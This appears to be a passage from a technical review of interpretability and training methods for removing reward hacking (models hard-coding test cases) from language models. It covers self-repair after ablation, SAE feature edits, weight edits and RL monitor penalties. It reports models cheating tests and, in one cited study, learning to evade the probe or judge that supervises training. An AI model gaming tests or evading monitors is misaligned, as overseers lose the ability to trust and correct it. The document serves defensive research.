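A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although its layer contains 11,008 neurons. But the neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that repaired most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. A developer therefore couldn't rely on disabling a short, fixed list of neurons to stop the repair.

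Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers each adjust the current guess at the next token to improve it. If a head is missing, a later head that can make the same adjustment may do so. In support of this, they found that some heads contributed less when a head's own output was added to its input, as though the adjustment had already been made. However, later heads don't seem to compensate at all for the loss of some heads with very basic functions, such as tracking the previous token.

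### Ablation as a dose

A single ablation can't show whether a later component switches on after damage or has been responding to the earlier component all along. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to find out by weakening components gradually instead of deleting them.

The researchers asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, had a large influence on the answer. They measured the answer by the verdict margin, the average logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one. Replacing the core neurons' values with those from the partner statement removed 53–57% of this margin.

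For a core neuron with activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. The dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint of its values on the two statements, so it no longer distinguishes them, and a dose of −1 sets it to its value on the partner statement. If the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, these doses set it to 6, 4 and 2 when the model reads the true statement.

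Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to some dose, given by

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

In this example, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the partner's value. On the false statement, the same edit is a dose of +2, so it strengthens the signal for "false" instead of removing it. Replacing an activation with its average is neutral across a balanced set of prompts, but not for each prompt. For one head in GPT-2 Small, the dose from this kind of ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40% of prompt pairs, compared with 8% for another head.

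Ahmad and colleagues argue that earlier studies unknowingly gave different prompts different doses. This could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, but the new experiments used tasks too different from theirs to show how much.

The same formula can describe ablating an SAE feature. If a feature has an activation of 6 when the model cheats and 0 when it responds honestly, ablation sets the feature to its honest value, which is a dose of −1. If the feature instead has an activation of 2 in honest responses, ablation pushes it below its honest value. This changes something that honest responses also use, so it can damage honest work.

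### Counterweights and relays

At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much various later units contributed to the answer. A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in the output of an attention head or MLP. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the partner statement, under a matching dose, and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. The result, $E_r$, is positive if unit $r$ supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it. They found that it roughly followed

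$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda ,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the unit's contribution at the neutral dose and $\gamma_r$ measures how its contribution changes with the core's signal. They call a unit with a negative $\gamma_r$ a counterweight, because it pulls harder against the core as the core's signal grows. A unit with a positive $\gamma_r$ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

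The neuron in the worked example would be a counterweight. If removing the first component counts as a dose of 0, the neuron has $\text{own}_r = -0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -1.0$, which gives −1.2 in the intact model and −0.2 after the ablation. At half strength, the law predicts −0.7, whereas a backup that switched on only after the signal was gone would still be at −1.2.

A neuron in layer 31 of the Mistral model behaved similarly. Its fitted values were −0.393 and −0.398, so it opposed the correct answer by about 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at the neutral dose, and by almost nothing once the core had the partner's values.

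Before trying any doses, Ahmad and colleagues selected units to test whose output weights strongly promote or suppress words such as "true", "false" and "lie". Of the 81 selected units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero after correction for multiple tests. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays, though units chosen in another way might divide differently. Among the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the cut-off.

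### Testing the law on new doses

The researchers fitted each line to doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested it at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically off by about 9% of the range over which a unit's contribution varied. The lines explained between 65% (Mistral) and 91% (Llama) of the variance in these new measurements.

This is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is exactly linear. The new doses lay between the ones used for fitting, so any smooth curve would have predicted the results reasonably well. A quadratic curve and simple interpolation between neighbouring measurements both predicted them better than the line did. At doses beyond −1, most responses levelled off and the law no longer held.

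Ahmad and colleagues also tested the law on the task where researchers first saw backup heads. In this task, GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. When the team altered the two main heads for the task, ten heads could have responded. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including heads that earlier researchers had labelled backups. One head had a slope of −0.886, seven times as steep as any other. Earlier work had found that this head suppresses whatever token the model is about to predict.

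Another head seemed not to follow the law, because its contribution fell and then rose again. When the researchers also fixed the dominant counterweight at its dosed value, this head's response became nearly linear and its slope almost quadrupled. One counterweight can therefore mask another's response, so counting them one at a time is risky.

### Was the opposition already there?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the intact model already contains components that oppose the core, and that an ablation releases this opposition rather than switching anything on. They also found that, apart from the gradual responses, the same units respond in the four models before instruction training.

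The model's weights also partly indicated which units would respond strongly. The researchers compared the direction the core writes with the directions each unit reads. Units with closer alignment tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. Someone planning an ablation could use this to look for likely counterweights in advance. However, alignment doesn't show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it predicted the size of a unit's effect in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope.

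"Already there" fits the units' sensitivity to the core better than their opposition to the correct answer. A few units in Llama had almost no effect in the intact model and began to support the correct answer as the core weakened. Others went from opposing it to supporting it. In Gemma, the strongest counterweight restored 17% of the margin that a full swap had erased on true statements, and 25% on false ones. Such a unit does take over some of the core's function, though gradually and without detecting damage. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight still opposed the correct answer at the same dose.

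Ahmad and colleagues found that LayerNorm explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units they checked, far less than the share Rushing and Nanda reported. The results don't conflict, because deleting a component usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping an activation for its partner's value doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues therefore say their low figure doesn't apply to deletion.

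The more serious limitation for reward hacking is that these experiments measured a true-or-false answer at a single token. The models were also much smaller than those developers now deploy, and the law held only for doses between −1 and +1. Ahmad and colleagues leave open whether the law applies when a model generates longer text. Writing a program with a special case takes many tokens, and later layers can respond differently at each one.

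### Behaviour spread over several features

An ablation can fail even if no later component changes its behaviour. Suppose a cheating token leads the honest token by 1.0, and three features each add 0.7 to that lead. Removing one feature leaves a lead of 0.3, so the model still cheats. Removing two puts the honest token ahead by 0.4. Each removal lowers the lead by exactly the feature's direct effect, so no self-repair is involved.

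SAEs can split up a behaviour in this way even when the model represents it as one direction. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how an SAE might divide a direction for colour among several features, each active only when colour appears with an unrelated factor, such as a particular grammatical role. In standard ReLU SAEs, about a quarter of the ten most dominant features belonged to redundant pairs. An SAE could similarly have one feature for special-casing a test in numerical code and another for doing so in code that processes text, and ablating the first would leave the second untouched.

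The split can also differ from one SAE to the next. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares SAEs trained on the same layer of an image model from different random seeds. Because one SAE's feature may correspond to several in another, the paper builds a replacement from up to eight features, adding at each step the one that brings the group's contribution closest to the original feature's. A developer could use the same procedure to find features that together reproduce a known cheating direction.

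Some of the features related to a behavior may have no effect on it. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) broke a refusal direction into a set of features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing, apologies and similar wording. Only one of them, which writes the token that opens a refusal, had the causal effect. A different feature best separated refusals from wrong answers. If ablating that feature changed nothing, it would be wrong to conclude that refusal must be spread over many features.

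Ablating the whole group at once avoids some of this confusion, as long as there is a matched control. Hoang and colleagues had one when they removed nine features together, but their experiment doesn't show how much each feature contributed. A developer who wants few side effects would need to know which features could stay.

Self-repair and spreading can also occur together. In models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues found that altering both at a low dose shifted later units by more than the sum of the effects of altering each alone. When only one was altered, the other had carried some of the signal. If two features contribute to cheating, ablating only one could understate both its importance and how much the model would compensate if the developer removed both.

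### Behaviour in the reconstruction error

Ablating more features doesn't help if the cheating depends on the reconstruction error, which contained about three quarters of the signal for the probe that detected hard-coded solutions. If the model's later layers use the activation in a similar way to the probe, a developer could remove every relevant feature and leave most of the cause of the cheating in place.

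Cheating can survive an ablation through the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that its features don't capture. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026) found in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* that a suppressed behaviour can return, mainly through this error, while the chosen features stay at their suppressed values. This can look exactly like self-repair, because ablating features that seemed well chosen has too little effect, but no later component has to compensate. Editing a plain direction avoids this particular weakness because it acts on the whole activation, including the error.

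### The missing experiment on reward hacking

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of self-repair after ablating features for reward hacking. The main experiments on self-repair ablate attention heads, layers and neurons while a model recalls facts, chooses between names or predicts ordinary text. McGrath and colleagues left open whether the Hydra effect occurs for features as well as for logits.

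Self-repair after a feature ablation is plausible. The public SAE for Llama 3.3 70B takes its input from layer 50 of 80, so 30 later layers could respond to the change. But the results for heads and neurons are a poor guide to the size of that response, because a feature's contribution to the residual stream may combine the outputs of many earlier components, and removing it is different from disabling any one of them. A feature in a middle layer may also have very little direct effect on the logits and work mainly through later layers. Rushing and Nanda's formula, which starts from the direct effect, would then be a poor measure of how much the model had compensated.

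The nearest evidence involving SAE features comes from McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering it towards an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one case, the model began answering a question about probability by discussing body positions, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The second attempt was mostly about probability, even though the steering was still active.

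The model restarted in 7.4% of about 4,900 steered answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. Four smaller models did so in less than 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 answers. Ablating 26 features associated with self-correction lowered the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%.

This recovery takes place over many tokens, unlike the self-repair described above, which happens within one pass through the layers. Much of it depends on the text the model has already written. Given an off-topic opening and no steering, the model corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases. After a restart, though, the steered model stayed on topic better than the preceding text alone could explain.

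A coding agent has many opportunities to recover in this way. An ablation might stop it from special-casing a test, but the agent might return to the idea several turns later, after another failed submission. We can't estimate how often this would happen from the 3.8% figure, because McKenzie and colleagues pushed the model towards an irrelevant subject, whereas a developer who ablates a cheating feature is trying to suppress something the model already tends to do.

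### Telling the explanations apart

A developer could distinguish the effects of self-repair, spreading and reconstruction error by starting from a failed ablation and adding one edit at a time. The developer would cut transcripts just before the model writes a special case and measure the cheating margin there. This margin is the logit of the token that begins the special case minus the logit of the token that begins an honest solution.

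To test for self-repair, the developer first has to find the later components that oppose the cheat. The developer weakens the feature in steps and measures each component's contribution to the margin at every step, as Ahmad and colleagues did for true-or-false answers. The developer then ablates the feature again while holding those components at their original activations. In the worked example, this would keep the later neuron at −1.2, and the logit would fall by the full 2.0.

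To test whether cheating is spread across several features, the developer ablates related features together with the first one. The developer tests whether the reconstruction error contributes to cheating by removing only the error's component along a direction that separates cheating from honest transcripts.

| Edit added to the failed ablation | If later layers compensate | If several features carry the cheat | If the error carries the cheat |
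|---|---|---|---|
| Hold counterweights at their original activations | Margin falls sharply | Little further change | Little further change |
| Ablate related features as well | Little further change | Margin falls sharply | Little further change |
| Remove the cheating direction from the error | Little further change | Little further change | Margin falls sharply |

Each extra edit needs a matching control. Depending on the edit, the control is to hold an equal number of other later components fixed, ablate other features with similar activity, or remove a random direction of similar size from the error. The first control matters most, because holding the components that compensate for the ablation at their original activations combines activations that would rarely occur together in normal use.

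More than one explanation can be true, so the results may be less clear than the table suggests. If removing related features lowers the margin only while the counterweights stay fixed, the cheat is probably spread over several features and later layers are also compensating. Testing all eight combinations of the three extra edits would reveal such cases. The developer should then repeat the most effective combination on complete tasks and count the hacks, because the model could still cheat later in the transcript even if the edits change its output at one token.

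If no combination lowers the margin, the feature may only have predicted the cheating without causing it. Before concluding that, the developer should also ablate the feature at earlier tokens, because later attention layers could still copy the same information from those tokens.

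## Can the removal be made permanent?

Most of the edits described so far use extra code to change the activations at each token while the model runs. The weights that produce the cheating stay the same, so anyone who runs the model without that code gets the cheating back. Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025) note in *CRISP* that this makes such edits ineffective for models released with open weights. To make a removal permanent, a developer has to change the weights, either by editing them directly or by training the model again.

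### Removing a direction from the weights

Everything in the residual stream comes from a matrix that writes to it. This is either the embedding matrix, which supplies each token's starting vector, or the output matrix of an attention or MLP layer. If $d$ is a direction of length one, the simplest permanent edit replaces each such matrix $W$ with

$$W' = (I - d\,d^\top)\,W .$$

For any input $x$, the edited matrix outputs $Wx - (d \cdot Wx)\,d$, which has no component along $d$. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) uses this edit to stop models from refusing requests. If any output biases are changed in the same way, the edit has exactly the same effect as removing $d$ from the residual stream at every layer while the model runs.

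The weight edit is broader than the edit Meek and colleagues made to Qwen, which changed only layer 35. A direction that represents hacking at layer 35 may represent something else at layer 5, and the weight edit deletes it there too. The weight edit also can't reproduce a cap, because a cap acts only where the reading exceeds a threshold, while a fixed matrix applies the same transformation to every token.

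*Thomson* (2026) tries to limit the side effects of such an edit. The direction to suppress comes from a difference in means. The edit also writes a second vector, at right angles to the first, that should reduce the edit's effect on other abilities such as tool use and multilingual text.

### Deleting a direction is not deleting a feature

The toy dictionary from earlier shows how the weight edit differs from feature ablation. Let $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_3 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that the third feature responds to special-casing a test. Removing $d_3$ from the weights multiplies everything they write by

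$$I - d_3 d_3^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.36 \end{pmatrix} .$$

The table compares the two edits at a token where the model special-cases a test and at one where it doesn't.

| Original activation | Active features | After ablating feature 3 | After the weight edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.0, 1.2) | $f_1 = 2$, $f_3 = 1.5$ | (2.1, 0) | (1.34, −1.01) |
| (2.0, 0) | $f_1 = 2$ | (2.0, 0) | (1.28, −0.96) |

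Feature ablation does not change the second token, because the third feature is inactive there, but the weight edit removes 36% of the token's component along $d_1$. The share the edit removes from any other direction is the square of that direction's cosine similarity with the deleted one. A similarity of 0.1 would mean a loss of only 1%, but the directions for hacking and for declining to hack in Qwen had a similarity of 0.35, so deleting the first from the weights would remove about 12% of the second.

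The weight edit does have one advantage. At the first token, it leaves nothing along $d_3$, not even the part in the reconstruction error.

No fixed change to the output matrices can exactly reproduce a feature ablation, because the feature activates only above a threshold. A developer who wanted the exact ablation would have to ship the SAE's encoder as part of the model. *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* (2025) argues that features work better for removing knowledge when the intervention depends on the context, which is harder to build into the weights.

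### Writing a feature edit into the weights

Researchers have found ways to approximate feature edits in the weights, though they developed these methods to erase knowledge rather than stop cheating. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) had earlier reported discouraging results from editing features at run time. Setting features to zero was ineffective, so the researchers had to push them to negative values, and the knowledge remained in the weights.

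Ashuach and colleagues fine-tune the model so that it suppresses the features itself. They pick features that are active more often and more strongly on target texts, such as virology abstracts, than on harmless texts from the same field. They then train an adapter to lower those features on the target texts while keeping the model's activations on harmless texts close to their original values. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on questions about hazardous biology fell from 68% to 31%, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell only from 77% to 74%. A developer could try the same method with transcripts of special-casing as the target texts and honest solutions as the harmless ones.

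Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, avoid fine-tuning. An MLP layer's output is a weighted sum of vectors stored in its output matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i .$$

Only the weights $a_i$ depend on the input, so the researchers can edit the vectors $v_i$ permanently. They encode each vector with an SAE trained on the layer's outputs and look for vectors in which the concept's features are strong. They set those features to negative values, decode the result, and write it back into the matrix.

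The method selects features by looking at which tokens each feature's direction promotes. This suits a subject with its own vocabulary, like Harry Potter, but is less suited to hard-coded answers, which use the same Python as any other program. The method also did worse on concepts without clear features, such as uranium.

### Repeating the fine-tuning without the concept

If fine-tuning introduced the fault, a developer can repeat the fine-tuning in a way that stops the model from learning the fault again. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues proposed a method for this, called concept ablation fine-tuning, in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025). An investigator finds the SAE features for the unwanted concept. The developer then takes the model from before fine-tuning and trains it on the same data, ablating those features throughout. The finished model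 runs without the ablation.

A simplified calculation explains why the benefit might last. Suppose a later layer reads the ablated activation $h'$ through a matrix $V$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output. For one token, plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the matrix by

$$\Delta V = -\eta\, g\, h'^\top , \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta V\, d = -\eta\, g\,(h' \cdot d) .$$

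If the ablation leaves nothing along $d$, so that $h' \cdot d = 0$, this update can't change how the layer responds to $d$. The concept returns to the activations when the ablation stops, but what the layer learned during fine-tuning doesn't depend on it. The model may still learn to use another direction that carries the same information.

Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on tasks where more than one rule fitted the training data. One task contained a spurious correlation with gender, which the method eliminated completely. In the other, each prompt mixed an intended multiple-choice question with one that the model should ignore, and the method succeeded in 12 of 16 versions. A companion abstract, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reports success in 13 of 17 cases and significantly worse results from ablating random features. This result makes it unlikely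 that an arbitrary disturbance during training would have worked as well.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, later used the method as a baseline for preventing the emergent misalignment that can follow training on insecure code or bad medical advice. They used two versions, one that ablates SAE features and one that ablates principal components of the activations. They object that ablation removes a concept even where the model needs it for the task. Their own method, GRASP, only prevents the model from developing new reliance on the concept during fine-tuning.

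GRASP fine-tunes the model twice. After the first run, it takes the pair of directions $u$ and $v$ that account for the largest part of each matrix's change, and discards the rest. The second run starts again from the original model and removes that pair from every gradient $G$:

$$G' = G - (u^\top G\, v)\, u\, v^\top .$$

On a 32-billion-parameter coding model, GRASP eliminated the misalignment and kept 98% of the fine-tuned model's task performance, beating every baseline on both measures. On a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, it reduced misalignment to about a fifth. GRASP achieved the best results in these tests without using an SAE or a label for the concept.

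GRASP assumes that the unwanted trait is similar in every training example and stands out more than the task does. This is plausible when every program in the dataset contains a hidden vulnerability, but less plausible in reinforcement learning, where a model may hack only a few problems at first.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that a similar-looking edit failed. It identified directions for a misaligned persona in the activations and kept them out of the weight updates throughout training. The model gave misaligned answers 26.6% of the time, compared with 26.7% without the edit. The persona directions overlapped strongly with misalignment in the activations, but were almost at right angles to the directions through which the update changed the model's behaviour. A direction for reward hacking could have the same problem. GRASP takes its directions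 from the update itself, which may explain its different result.

### When training finds a way round

Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalise features during fine-tuning instead of ablating them. For a feature that promotes misalignment, let $z$ be its activation in the model being trained and $z_0$ its activation in a frozen copy of the original. The penalty is

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{ReLU}(z - z_0)^2\right] ,$$

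so the model can go on using the feature as much as it did before, but pays for using it more. The researchers chose features from a Llama model trained to give wrong financial advice, then applied the penalty in six domains. At one setting, misalignment fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.

With prolonged fine-tuning, though, the misalignment came back. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found signs that the model had rerouted it through other features or layers. If training keeps pushing towards a behaviour, the penalty may delay it but not prevent it.

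Reinforcement learning would probably work against the removal more strongly than fine-tuning did, because a reward hack directly earns reward, while the broad misalignment in the fine-tuning experiments was a by-product of the data. Wu and Tang's experiment is consistent with this, since Phi-4-mini's hack rate was still above 70% after training with a shortcut direction suppressed throughout.

All these training methods address a fault that someone has already discovered, at least in a first training run. They require the earlier version of the model, the training data, and enough computing power to repeat the training, so a developer who has only the finished model can't use them.

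### Internals and simpler methods during reinforcement learning

If the developer has to repeat reinforcement learning anyway, reading the model's internals is only one way to keep the hack from returning. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compared several. It trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems with a loophole that let the model replace the function that ran the tests. The model hacked or tried to hack 0.09% of the time before training, and hacked 79% of the time afterward.

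The most successful intervention based on internals penalized the model whenever a linear probe on its activations flagged an answer as a hack. None of the three runs learned to hack, although the probe was only 80% accurate during training. A penalty based on the true labels also kept hacking near zero. When the researchers flipped some of those labels to make them 90% accurate, one of three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate was 15%. They suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking, but three runs per method is too few to be sure that it works better than the 90% accurate labels.

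A penalty from a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave some protection, but it reduced coding performance more than the probe did. The judge was only about 50% accurate during training. *Steering RL Training* attributes much of this to limits on cost and time, so a better judge might match the probe. Another black-box method, which adds a request for the hack to the system prompt during training and removes it afterwards, gave very uneven results.

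The benchmark supports using a plain probe but provides little evidence about SAEs, because it didn't test SAE features. Models can also learn to evade the probe or judge that supervises their training, as they did in the follow-up study, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. With redesigned monitors, the study cut hacking from 70–100% to 0% in two other environments, medical chat and biographies.

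A method that uses no monitor may do about as well. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* penalises the model for changing its token predictions on the prompt, but not on the response. The penalty kept hack rates below 3% on three tasks where ordinary training produced rates of up to 100%.

### Does later training bring it back?

Further training can undo a weight edit that looked permanent. Earlier studies of unlearning had found that models quickly recover supposedly erased knowledge, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for this using a method from Deeb and Roger. They fine-tuned each edited model on text about the erased concept, leaving out any text that answered the test questions. If accuracy on those questions rises, the model must have kept some of the knowledge.

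This retraining raised the edited Llama model's accuracy on the erased concepts from 7.7% to 65.4% of its original level, and the edited Gemma model's from 14.3% to 51.5%. With the four other methods tested on Llama, accuracy recovered to between 93% and 103% of the original, so editing features in the weights lasted better than the alternatives but was far from permanent.

*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) ran a similar test on the fine-tuning method from *CRISP*. It also tested RMU, which uses no SAE and pushes the model's activations on target texts towards random vectors. The table gives Llama's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about 18 concepts. The unedited model scored 84.4%, and guessing would score 25%.

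| Edit | After erasure | After relearning |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features (*CRISP*) | 36.9% | 76% |
| SAE features and token embeddings | 26.9% | 52% |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU and token embeddings | 22.2% | 47% |
| Matrix factorisation and token embeddings | 29.1% | 35% |

The SAE-based edit lost about four-fifths of its effect and held up no better than RMU. Editing the embeddings of tokens related to the concept helped both. The most durable edit changed the weights directly and used matrix factorisation, another way of splitting activations into features. Together with Gur-Arieh's results, this suggests that how an edit changes the weights may matter more than whether an SAE chose the target.

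The question format also matters. After the *CRISP* edit, Llama's accuracy was only 4.8% when it had to write its own answers, so it could still recognise many answers that it no longer produced. Similarly, a developer who checked only whether a model still wrote special cases could miss that it was still able to write them.

Whether a removal lasts also depends heavily on what the later training contains. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model's weights, without using an SAE, to suppress a memorised secret. Training on the secret restored it in one to three steps, but fifty steps on background text from the same domain did not, even though a probe could still detect the secret perfectly in the edited model's activations. Likewise, the removal of a reward hack might survive ordinary fine-tuning, but the hack might return quickly if reinforcement learning rewards it again.

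Nobody seems to have run a relearning test on a reward hack removed by an SAE-based edit, and the results for removed knowledge may not carry over to hacks. Embedding edits work on concepts that have their own words, but no particular words go with special-casing a test. A model can also discover a hack from scratch, even if no trace of it remains. In *Steering RL Training*, a model that almost never hacked at first found the loophole and was hacking regularly within 80 to 100 training steps.

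A fair test of the removal would compare the edited model with one that had never learned the hack. The developer would train both in the same flawed environment and count the steps until each began to hack. If the edited model began much sooner, the edit had left some of the hack in place. If both took equally long, the removal was probably as complete as it could be, but the hack would still come back with training in that environment unless someone fixed its tests.
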